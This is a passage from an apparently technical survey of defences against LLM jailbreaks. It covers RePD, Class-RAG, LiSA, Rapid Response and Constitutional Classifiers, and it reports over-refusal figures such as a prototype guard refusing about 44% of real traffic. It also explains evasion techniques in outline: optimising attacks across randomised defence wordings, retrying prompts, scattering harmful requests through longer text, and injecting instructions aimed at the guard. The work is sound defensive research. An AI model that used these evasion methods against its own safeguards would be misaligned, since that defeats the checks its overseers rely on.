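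A later defence, *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025), uses a language model to summarise the strategy of each known attack, then searches those summaries instead of the templates. Two jailbreaks with no wording in common could then match if they rely on the same trick. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) drops the library and fine-tunes the model to work out the intention behind a request before it responds, which brings back the need to train each model.

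### Rewording the instructions at random

An attacker who knows RePD's instructions can optimise a jailbreak against them. Wang and colleagues therefore randomly replace some of the words in the instructions with similar ones for every query. They tested this version against attackers who, they say, know the whole process. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Self-Reminder | Paraphrasing | RePD, fixed wording | RePD, random wording |
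|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97 | 85 | 76 | 6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 87 | 79 | 73 | 3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 76 | 76 | 71 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 76 | 82 | 54 | 11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73 | 80 | 42 | 9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71 | 73 | 42 | 4 |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 92 | 49 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 69 | 30 | 5 | 16 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 25 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73 | 52 | 4 | 23 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79 | 37 | 1 | 16 |

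With fixed wording, attacks on Vicuna and Llama-2 succeeded 42% to 76% of the time. Separating the request evidently gives these models limited protection once the attacker can prepare for it. Random wording cut the rates to between 2% and 11%, so nearly all of RePD's apparent strength against these attackers comes from swapping words.

In contrast, random wording makes all five newer models more vulnerable. In their text, Wang and colleagues describe only an improvement. Someone may have swapped the two columns for these rows, which would make the results consistent, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

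The larger doubt concerns the attackers. For GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, Wang and colleagues used the published code and left most default settings unchanged. GCG, for example, ran for 1,000 steps. By default, GCG searches for a string $x$ that minimises a loss $L(x, w)$ for one fixed surrounding text $w$, where a low loss means the model is likely to comply. If the defence then picks another wording, the string may no longer fit. An attacker who knew about the randomisation would instead generate $m$ wordings and minimise the average,

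$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x, w_i),$$

which favours strings that work whatever the wording. This takes roughly $m$ times as much computation, but it needs no new idea. The listed settings include nothing of the kind. PAIR and TAP come closer to a fair test if they ran against the live defence, because they would have met a new wording at each attempt, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The low rates therefore show that random wording disrupts attacks built for fixed text, a weaker finding than the robustness Wang and colleagues claim (standards for such tests come up again under attackers who know the defence).

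Randomness has failed to stop strong attacks elsewhere. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes tests of SmoothLLM, which randomly changes the user's prompt. The attacker developed the attack prompts against the undefended models, without adapting them to SmoothLLM. One attack based on random search still succeeded 68% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on GPT-4, though only 4% on GPT-3.5 and never on Llama-2. RePD alters its own instructions instead of the user's text, so its results could differ, but they could as easily vary this much between models.

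Random wording also gives the attacker a new chance with each attempt. If a jailbreak works with 6% of wordings, and each wording is drawn independently, the chance that it works at least once in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.94^{20}$, or about 71%. An average of 6% might instead come from a few jailbreaks that always work and many that never do, and then repetition wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues report only averages, which can't distinguish these cases, but sending each prompt 20 times would show which is closer to the truth.

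## Retrieving labelled examples for a filter: Class-RAG

Safety Context Retrieval and RePD both leave the decision to the model that answers the user. A developer can instead give the retrieved examples to a guard, which only has to judge whether a prompt is safe. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe a guard of this kind that they built at Meta. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who designed Safety Context Retrieval.)

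Class-RAG is designed to respond to new kinds of harm without retraining a classifier. The paper estimates that retraining takes several days to weeks, while a change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, but it does not report timing either process. Training the guard took less than 3.5 GPU-hours, so most of the delay in retraining must come from collecting data, labelling it and testing the new model. New library entries need labels too, so the time saved depends on how much of the data collection and testing a developer is willing to skip.

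### How the guard reaches a verdict

The library has a safe half and an unsafe half. Each entry holds a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label. When a new prompt arrives, the system computes its embedding and finds the two nearest entries in each half, by straight-line distance between embeddings. The guard, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, then receives the four examples with their explanations, followed by the new prompt.

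Two of the four examples are always safe, so the guard receives evidence for both verdicts. Safety Context Retrieval cannot provide this because its library contains only refusals.

Chen and colleagues trained the guard on 61,128 prompts from CoPro, a dataset of unsafe prompts for image generators and safe rewrites of them. The guard learned to write its verdict first, then cite the examples it had used, then explain the verdict. Because the verdict comes first, the guard can save time in use by stopping after one token. The system's score is the probability that this token is "unsafe". The guard never generates the explanation in use, so a developer who wonders why it blocked a prompt can only look at the four retrieved examples.

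One printed training case shows how fine the distinctions can be. The prompt describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel. The nearest unsafe example is almost the same sentence, labelled unsafe because surgery might encourage self-harm. The nearest safe example also describes a surgeon with a scalpel, but calls the hand "confident" instead of "steady". The dataset labels the prompt "unsafe". It is hard to see what rule a guard could learn from this, and training on such cases may just teach it to copy the label of the closest match.

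### Choosing examples for the library

CoPro sorts its prompts by concept. Within each concept, Chen and colleagues used k-means clustering, which divides embeddings into a chosen number of groups by assigning each one to the group with the nearest average. They made seven groups of safe prompts and seven of unsafe ones and kept the most central prompt from each, which gave 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries. This keeps the library small and varied, since near-copies tend to fall into the same group.

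A larger Llama model wrote the explanations, and apparently nobody checked them thoroughly. In one printed example, the explanation for an unsafe entry is just an error message, "fail to query metagen".

Chen and colleagues built a second library from two other datasets in much the same way, but discarded any group with fewer than two prompts. That removes unusual prompts, but it would also remove the first report of a new attack, so a developer who wanted to block the attack quickly would have to add it by hand.

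### What the score measures

The guard produces a probability, so someone has to choose a threshold for blocking. A lower threshold catches more unsafe prompts but also blocks more safe ones. *Precision* is the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard blocks. Chen and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. It measures how well the guard ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones.

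Suppose a test has two unsafe and two safe prompts, and the guard ranks them, from most to least suspicious, as unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe. It can catch one unsafe prompt by blocking only the first prompt, with a precision of 1. To catch both, it has to block the first three, with a precision of 2/3. Its score is the average of these two precisions, about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of unsafe prompts in the test.

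AUPRC does not give a false refusal rate, because it is not tied to a single blocking threshold. The paper includes a count of wrongly flagged safe prompts only for CoPro, where the guard flagged 3 of 8,184. There is no count for the datasets the guard was not trained on, where mistakes are more likely.

### Adding examples from new datasets

On CoPro's own test prompts, Class-RAG had an AUPRC of 1.000. A guard that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned from the same Llama model without retrieval had the same score, so this test was too easy to show whether retrieval helps.

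The main experiment used two other datasets of image prompts. Unsafe Diffusion (UD) resembles CoPro, and Class-RAG already scored 0.917 on it. I2P++ was much harder. It combines I2P, a collection of unsafe prompts, with captions from a public set of photographs. The public release of I2P has 4,703 prompts, about 16% of the 29,717 in I2P++, so random ranking would score about 0.16. The plain guard scored 0.165. Because of distribution shift, a guard that was perfect on its own kind of data did hardly better than chance on I2P++.

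With its original library, Class-RAG did only slightly better on I2P++, scoring 0.229. After Chen and colleagues added 1,691 examples from the two new datasets, it scored 0.791 without retraining.

They also tried smaller additions. The next table gives the average AUPRC over plain prompts and eight obfuscated versions of them, such as ones with typing errors.

| External examples added | I2P++ | UD |
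|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| 212 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

Another table in the paper lists the last I2P++ average as 0.912, but the nine scores above it average about 0.68, so 0.912 must be a mistake.

The first 212 examples brought 60% of the total gain on I2P++, but a developer would probably gain less from the first 212 reports of a new problem. Chen and colleagues clustered 9,264 labelled prompts to make the full library, then clustered that library again to make the smaller ones, so even the smallest contains examples from the whole range.

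These prompts also came from the same datasets as the test, which makes the adaptation easier than it would be in practice. In I2P++, all the unsafe prompts come from one source and all the safe ones from another, so a guard could score well just by telling photo captions from prompts written for image generators. The added examples would help it do that, since they include labelled prompts of both kinds. Some of the rise from 0.229 to 0.791 may therefore come from recognising a writing style.

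Poorly matched examples can hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues gave the guard no examples, its average on I2P++ was 0.303, compared with 0.235 when it had four examples from the original library. It also did better on UD without examples (0.932 against 0.914). This supports the idea, raised earlier for Safety Context Retrieval, of withholding examples when nothing in the library is close enough. Adding more well-matched examples helped, but with diminishing returns. With the enlarged library, the I2P++ average rose from 0.632 with two examples to 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight.

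Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the plain guard on the 1,691 added examples. Their experiment shows that updating the library works, but not whether a short round of retraining on the same data would have worked at least as well.

### Typing errors and stray spaces

The obfuscated prompts are a mild form of attack. A software library altered the text in eight ways, including capitalising letters, inserting punctuation, merging words and splitting words. On CoPro, Class-RAG averaged 0.938 across these and the unchanged prompts, compared with 0.908 for the plain guard. On a second test set, which the paper labels out-of-distribution, the averages were closer, at 0.920 for Class-RAG and 0.915 for the plain guard, and Class-RAG did worse than the plain guard on merged words and split words.

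On I2P++ with the full library, inserted punctuation cut the score from 0.791 to 0.318. The search is probably part of the problem, because the embedding no longer represents the meaning of words well once they are broken up. In one example, a caption about a clock tower has stray spaces inside its words, and the system retrieves entries about an old man telling stories and a dancer at a festival.

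Capital letters, oddly, raised the score to 0.843.

These changes were the same for every prompt and did not depend on the guard's response, whereas an adaptive attacker would try changes until one got through. The tests also did not include any chat jailbreaks. The prompts describe pictures, usually in a sentence, and none has a request hidden inside a long template. Class-RAG might handle templates well, since the search in Safety Context Retrieval found them easily among plain requests, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. They warn that their guard may be open to prompt injection, in which the prompt includes instructions to the guard.

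### Reversing the labels

Editing the library can correct the guard only if the guard follows the retrieved examples. To test this, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the original library, removed the explanations, and reran the guard on CoPro prompts. The verdict changed from safe to unsafe for 8,142 of the 8,184 safe prompts (99.49%), but from unsafe to safe for only 1,115 of the 9,076 unsafe prompts (12.29%). The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which taught the model to recognise unsafe content regardless of how the examples are labelled.

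Developers can therefore dependably make the guard block more by adding unsafe examples. Adding safe examples to correct false refusals looks much less dependable, and Chen and colleagues list this as a weakness to work on. This is a serious limitation for a jailbreak library. If safe examples worked more dependably, the library could store harmless questions in jailbreak templates as safe examples, to keep the guard from learning to block the template itself.

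However, this evidence is indirect, because following the library in this test meant labelling a truly unsafe prompt safe. The guard may be easier to correct when the prompt it blocked is harmless. A direct test would collect harmless prompts that the guard blocks, add similar ones to the safe half of the library, and count how many verdicts change. CoPro had only three such prompts, too few for this test.

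The same resistance limits the damage from some labelling errors. A harmful prompt labelled safe will probably have little effect, but a harmless prompt labelled unsafe could cause the filter to block similar prompts. Reviewers who have time to check only part of the library should start with the examples labelled unsafe.

### Retests by other researchers

Two other groups have tested Class-RAG as a baseline for their own systems, with mixed results. They report either precision $P$ and recall $R$ separately or F1, which combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

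*CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) tested Class-RAG on Chinese moderation data with five harmful categories and one harmless one. Class-RAG averaged an F1 of 75.5%, compared with 64.3% for the same Qwen model without training and 84.2% for plain fine-tuning. The paper's own method scored 89.2%. It uses retrieved examples only to prepare training data, so the finished guard needs no library but can't be updated by adding an entry to one.

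Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, tested Class-RAG on posts from the social network Xiaohongshu. It did slightly better than fine-tuning, with average precision of 79.5% against 77.2% and average recall of 78.6% against 76.6%. They then added exemptions to the policy, for example for posts that discuss one person factually, which changed the labels of 20% of the posts. Class-RAG's average precision fell to 66.0% and its average recall to 66.1%.

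That fall is about what we would expect if the guard had kept giving its old answers. A guard that is right 79% of the time and does not adapt would stay right on 79% of the four fifths of posts whose risk levels did not change, or 63% of all posts, and would get a few of the rest right by chance. Lu and colleagues describe Class-RAG's library as editable but do not say whether they relabelled it. If they did, the result would fit the flipped-label test, because the exemptions moved posts to *lower* risk levels. Otherwise, we can learn little about Class-RAG from it.

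CaseLaw retrieves the 16 cases nearest to a post. Each case votes for its own label if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case. If no case qualifies, a person decides. CaseLaw has no classifier that could override a corrected label, so changing a case's label always changes its vote. After relabelling, average precision and recall were 82.9% and 82.8%, only slightly lower than the 84.6% and 83.9% under the old policy.

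Voting makes the library's composition more important. When three quarters of CaseLaw's 40,000 cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates, its average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. A jailbreak library could have the same problem, because prompts made from one template are near-duplicates. F1 fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Class-RAG avoids this imbalance by always taking two examples from each half.

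### Guards that retrieve rules

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), the best-documented of the later guards, retrieves written rules instead of examples. It uses an ordinary language model as the guard, without changing its weights. When users report a wrong verdict, a larger model turns the report into a general rule that recommends either "allow" or "refuse". One rule allows professionals in confidential roles to share public information. If similar reports have different labels, LiSA adds narrower rules. For instance, it might allow colleagues to share details for routine coordination but refuse sharing a client's insurance records.

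A general rule drawn from one report may be wrong, so LiSA waits for evidence before using it. For each rule it counts the supporting cases, $s$, and the contradicting ones, $c$, including the reports that the rule came from, and computes

$$\text{Conf} = Q_\delta\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big).$$

The Beta distribution describes how accurate the rule might be, given those counts, and $Q_\delta$ takes a cautious value from its lower end. With $\delta = 0.1$ (an invented setting), the true accuracy has a 90% chance of exceeding this value. When nothing contradicts the rule, the formula reduces to $\delta^{1/(1+s)}$, so one supporting case gives a confidence of 0.32 and ten give 0.81. The developer sets separate thresholds for "allow" and "refuse" rules, and can require more evidence for rules that make the guard more permissive.

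Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use. After each day, they gave the guard the correct labels only for cases it had got wrong. In some runs, they reversed a random share of those labels to imitate mistaken users. The table gives final F1 scores, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Guard | Correct reports | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Synapse (retrieves past cases) | 0.891 | 0.863 |
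| ReasoningBank (retrieves general rules) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Synapse is the closest of these to Class-RAG. General rules worked better than stored cases when the reports were correct, but their performance dropped more when some reports were wrong, because one bad rule can affect many later decisions. The confidence check accounts for much of LiSA's stability. Without it, LiSA scored 0.854 when 20% of the reports were wrong.

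These results are encouraging for correcting both a guard's wrong refusals and its wrong permissions, since the rules can permit as well as forbid. But the F1 score combines the two kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether LiSA corrects both equally well. The benchmarks cover privacy decisions and harmful tasks for AI agents, not chat jailbreaks. Random errors are also easier to withstand than false reports from someone trying to establish a particular rule.

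Other designs retrieve different material. The guard in *RePolicy* (2026) reads short descriptions of the available safety policies, selects those that seem to apply, and then reads their full text. *RAR* (2025) needs no separate guard. It adds "negative documents" to the collection that a question-answering system already searches, so that retrieving one leads to a rejection. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes guards that classify a prompt by comparing the answering model's internal states with stored ones, so no classifier has to be trained.

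*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) applies that last idea to jailbreaks. The system stores internal states from known attacks and from harmless prompts. For a new prompt, it retrieves the most similar states from each group, averages each set, and assigns the label of the closer average. One model then drafts a response, and another checks whether answering or refusing was right, which can overturn the label. The paper claims 98% detection accuracy in its abstract but an average of 85% in its introduction, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

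The system then automatically stores each prompt's internal state under the final label, so it can be updated faster than Class-RAG, where a person has to supply the label. But if a jailbreak gets past both stages, the system could store it as a harmless example, making similar attacks harder to detect.

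## Fine-tuning a filter on a few observed attacks: Rapid Response

The Class-RAG experiments did not include an obvious comparison with retraining the guard on the same examples that went into the library. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues published a comparison of this kind for chat jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*, which also introduced the benchmark that later supplied test prompts for Safety Context Retrieval. They believe that nobody yet knows how to build a model that resists every jailbreak. Even representation rerouting, one of the strongest defences of the time, failed publicly within hours of its release. They propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples, block the whole class of attack.

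Ready-made guards need updating. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models. The guard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of prompts in three kinds of jailbreak that it had not seen in training. The *SoK* on guards by Wang, Ji and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate averaged 22.7% over nine sets of jailbreaks and ranged from 2% to 91%. About 70% of the prompts got past the guard, so the model itself must have stopped more attacks than the guard did.

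### A thousand variants from one jailbreak

A classifier trained on one reported jailbreak might learn to block only that exact text. Peng and colleagues therefore have Llama-3.1-70B write many more prompts like it, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. The model receives the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request, summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak, then writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to the new request. They ran this step 1,000 times for each type of attack.

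In Rapid Response, the language model only has to imitate an example of the attack. Unlike in Safety Context Retrieval and RePD, the developer doesn't have to run the attack on other requests or cut out its template. The method therefore also works for PAIR, which has no template, and for a prompt found in a chat log without any explanation.

The imitations often go wrong, and Peng and colleagues show some of the failures. One variant of a Skeleton Key prompt was supposed to ask how to make a bomb, but asks how to make a device that warns neighbours of an emergency. This puts a harmless request into the training data as something to block, which could teach a guard to react to the attack's format alone. Another variant, which they present as a success, keeps the format of ReNeLLM but asks about self-harm instead of identity theft. This mistake does little damage, since the prompt is still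 a harmful request in the right format. Peng and colleagues don't describe any step that removes such failures.

### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues tried five defences, each built from the observed jailbreaks and their variants.

The simplest, Regex, uses regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For every jailbreak and variant, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a pattern to match it. If the pattern misses the jailbreak or matches a prompt from a harmless set, Claude gets the error back and tries again, up to five times in all. The system blocks any prompt that matches a pattern.

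Guard fine-tuning trains an existing guard, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2, on about 6,000 jailbreaks and variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA .$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. With $r = 8$, as in the paper, and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Training goes through the 12,000 prompts once in batches of 32, so the update takes 375 steps. Peng and colleagues then set the blocking threshold so that the system refuses about as often as it did before.

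The third method, Embedding, doesn't use a language model to judge the prompt. It computes the prompt's embedding $e$ and estimates the probability of a jailbreak as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot e + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Each harmless prompt counts five times as much as a jailbreak in training, presumably to limit false refusals.

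Guard Few-shot, the retrieval method, uses the same Llama Guard 2 without changing its weights. When a prompt arrives, the system finds the five stored jailbreaks or variants with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the guard's input as examples. This resembles Class-RAG, except that the library, as described, doesn't appear to include any safe examples.

The last method, Defense Prompt, adds a short reminder to the user's prompt and lets the answering model decide whether to refuse. Claude writes a reminder for each known jailbreak and revises it until the model resists the jailbreak but still answers a similar harmless prompt. The reminder must not simply tell the model to refuse. For a new prompt, the system looks for a similar stored prompt and adds its reminder. Defense Prompt is therefore also a retrieval defence, but it retrieves an instruction instead of an example. The reminder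 comes after the user's text, the position that worked best in the experiments on SafeEnd.

### The benchmark

RapidResponseBench, the benchmark for these methods, contains six attacks. For each attack, Peng and colleagues made a training set, an "in-distribution" test set, and an "out-of-distribution" test set with an altered version of the attack. Each set used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, with no overlap between sets.

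| Attack | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | Adds translated and misspelled words |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits in a table or program to complete | The request sits in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks the model to change its rules | Adds one more instruction |
| Many-shot | The prompt includes many harmful exchanges | Includes more exchanges |
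| Crescendo | The conversation escalates over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | The request is in code | Uses a different code |

The altered versions imitate an attacker who reworks a jailbreak after a developer blocks it. They are still variations on known attacks, since each defence receives at least one example of every strategy. The benchmark does not test how well a defence handles a strategy outside the original six.

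The answering models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with Llama Guard 2 filtering its inputs. A judge built on Llama-3-70B determined which attacks succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, perhaps through slow human review, but not while the user is waiting for an answer.

Ordinary many-shot prompts never got past the guard, which is widely used, so Peng and colleagues tried a form of prompt injection, adding text that addressed the guard directly. The attack then worked on two of the three models, but never on GPT-4o.

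For harmless prompts, the benchmark uses WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from which automatic filters have removed inappropriate content.

### Results after one example

Guard fine-tuning did best. With one example of each attack, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the original attacks and 93.6% on the altered ones. These reductions are relative, so if half of the attempts had succeeded before the update, about 0.2% of the original attacks and 3.2% of the altered ones would succeed after it.

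Peng and colleagues plot the results by model and by number of examples and give few exact values for the other methods. The table summarises their written description of the results.

| Method | What an update changes | Original attacks | Altered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | The guard's weights | Largest reduction | Largest reduction |
| Regex | A list of patterns | More than 15-fold reduction after one example | Much weaker than on the originals |
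| Embedding | A small classifier | Improves with more examples | Much weaker than on the originals |
| Guard Few-shot | The library of examples | Improves with more examples | Holds up better than Regex and Embedding |
| Defense Prompt | The library of reminders | Improves with more examples | Sometimes better than on the originals |

The Regex result fits the idea that most jailbreaks of one type share a lot of text. A pattern can catch that text very reliably, but an attacker can get around it by changing the text. Guard Few-shot kept more of its effect, perhaps because the guard can recognise that a prompt resembles the examples even when the wording differs.

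Much of guard fine-tuning's lead depended on the variants. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of variants, always starting from one observed example per attack, and averaged success rates across the original and altered attacks. Attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded about 12% of the time without variants and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 attempts at writing variants per attack. Variants roughly halved the attack success rates for Regex and Embedding. Defense Prompt hardly improved, but without variants it had done better than guard fine-tuning and Regex.

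The number of variants mattered more than their quality. The models used to write them ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Switching from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attack success rate against guard fine-tuning by about 40%, though the decline was not steady across models. Results for the other methods hardly changed.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Guard Few-shot and guard fine-tuning used the same guard and the same jailbreaks to protect the same models. Fine-tuning stopped more of both the original and the altered attacks, and it added the fewest refusals on WildChat. A developer with Llama Guard 2, a model that can write jailbreak variants and a little computing time would do better to fine-tune the guard than to show it examples.

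It is less clear that this holds for retrieval guards in general, because Guard Few-shot is a very basic one. Peng and colleagues did not train it to use retrieved examples, whereas Class-RAG's guard was fine-tuned on tens of thousands of prompts with retrieved examples. Guard Few-shot searches for examples with *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a small embedding model that by default processes only the first 256 tokens of a text, and several attacks in the benchmark are much longer. Safety Context Retrieval used an embedding model with 7 billion parameters and a far longer limit.

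Llama Guard 2 can also take in only 8,192 tokens, and the system cuts out the middle of any prompt that is too long. Five retrieved many-shot jailbreaks could easily reach that limit, since each contains many exchanges. Peng and colleagues don't discuss how this affected Guard Few-shot. A developer could avoid the problem by storing shortened examples or using a guard with a longer limit.

The comparison of refusal rates favours fine-tuning for a different reason. The fine-tuned guard was trained on thousands of harmless prompts from WildChat, the same source as the test prompts, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped. They also adjusted its threshold to keep refusals steady, but don't describe doing so for Guard Few-shot. Guard Few-shot was given five jailbreaks before every prompt it classified, including harmless prompts. Adding safe examples and adjusting its threshold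 might have narrowed the gap.

Neither method was tested on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, training on jailbreaks without harmless lookalikes led a model to refuse more than half of such prompts. The harmless half of Peng and colleagues' training data consists of ordinary WildChat queries, few of which probably resemble the six attacks, so the fine-tuned guard may also refuse harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The small increase in refusals on WildChat wouldn't reveal this.

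The experiment also updates the guard for all six attacks at once, whereas in practice reports arrive one at a time over months. A developer would have to either retrain the guard from the beginning after each report or train it a little further each time, which risks damaging what it has already learned. Retrieval avoids this problem because adding an entry to the library leaves the old ones unchanged. This is one of the main reasons to prefer retrieval, so an experiment with a single update isn't enough to choose between the two methods.

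Speed is the other main reason, but Peng and colleagues don't report how long any of their updates took. The 375 training steps would be quick on modern hardware. Writing several thousand variants with a large model probably takes longer, but Guard Few-shot uses the variants too. Compared with guard fine-tuning, it therefore saves only the time for the training run and any tests the developer runs on the new guard.

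### When a quick response is enough

Even an instant update comes after the first successful attacks. Suppose that a jailbreak yields $r$ harmful answers a day, that the developer takes $D$ days to notice it and that the update takes another $U$ days. The attackers then get

$$r\,(D + U)$$

harmful answers in total. With the invented values $r = 10$, $D = 20$ and $U = 5$, that makes 250. Cutting the update from five days to an hour brings the total down to about 200, while noticing the attack in half the time brings it down to 150. Retrieval can shorten only $U$.

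Peng and colleagues discuss several ways to shorten $D$, including monitoring the system's traffic and rewarding people who report jailbreaks. Monitoring works best if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use the same techniques as malicious users. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before using it for something dangerous.

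How much the delay matters depends on the harm. If an attacker needs weeks of conversation with a jailbroken model, the developer has time to intervene. If one answer can cause serious damage, blocking the next attempt is too late. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer needs a guard that stops attacks before anyone has reported them.

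### Constitutional Classifiers

Several of the same researchers helped Anthropic build guards for this purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guards trained on data generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for every category in the list. The developers also translate and rephrase these, put them into the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. They add harmless prompts to limit false refusals.

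One classifier then checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop it partway through. In Rapid Response, the guard learns what a particular attack looks like, whereas this guard learns mainly which subjects to block. That should help with new jailbreaks, since the attacker still needs an answer about the same subject. But the guard covers only the subjects in its constitution, which in these tests were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

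Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, although nine did for more than six questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless in practice.

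The improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. According to Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it lowered the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues note that refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry, which an average over all traffic does not show.

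The paper and the article describe the attacks slightly differently. The article reports 10,000 generated prompts in total. The paper describes the test set as jailbreaks held out from training, and elsewhere counts 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Either way, a substantial number of the test jailbreaks were new to the classifiers, and no developer had to add examples of them first.

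Another part of the experiment compares prompting with examples and training more directly. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a guard and put 32 examples from the training data in its prompt. The trained classifiers were built from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but had a lower attack success rate and fewer extra refusals. They also needed less computing. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' result, but the 32 examples appear to have been the same for every query. Choosing examples to suit each query might have worked better.

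It would probably also have needed more compute. Sharma and colleagues estimated the prompted guard's compute by assuming that the system could process the long prompt once and reuse the result. Retrieved examples change with each query, so the system has to process most of them every time.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make the improved system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, but only in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked across the questions. The 339 people who got at least one answer spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the test. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. The result still supports the premise of Rapid Response, because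 a guard that had done well against thousands of generated attacks failed within a week of public testing.

### The 2026 successor

Attackers could get past the first classifiers by scattering a harmful request through a longer text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks of prompt and answer with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. This improved protection but required 50% more computation, so they looked for ways to avoid running a large classifier on every conversation.

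Their final system starts with a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the answering model's internal state. Like the Embedding method in Rapid Response, it multiplies a list of numbers by learned weights and adds the results. The answering model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

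If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

Suppose the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1, where higher means more likely harmful. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.65, so the classifier lowers the score but leaves it positive. Only about 5.5% of real traffic reached this second stage. The first stage never refuses anything itself, so it can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

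The next table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The table shows compute relative to the first row.

| System | Computing cost (%) | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
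| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the paper, puts the extra compute at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4. This fits the earlier figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

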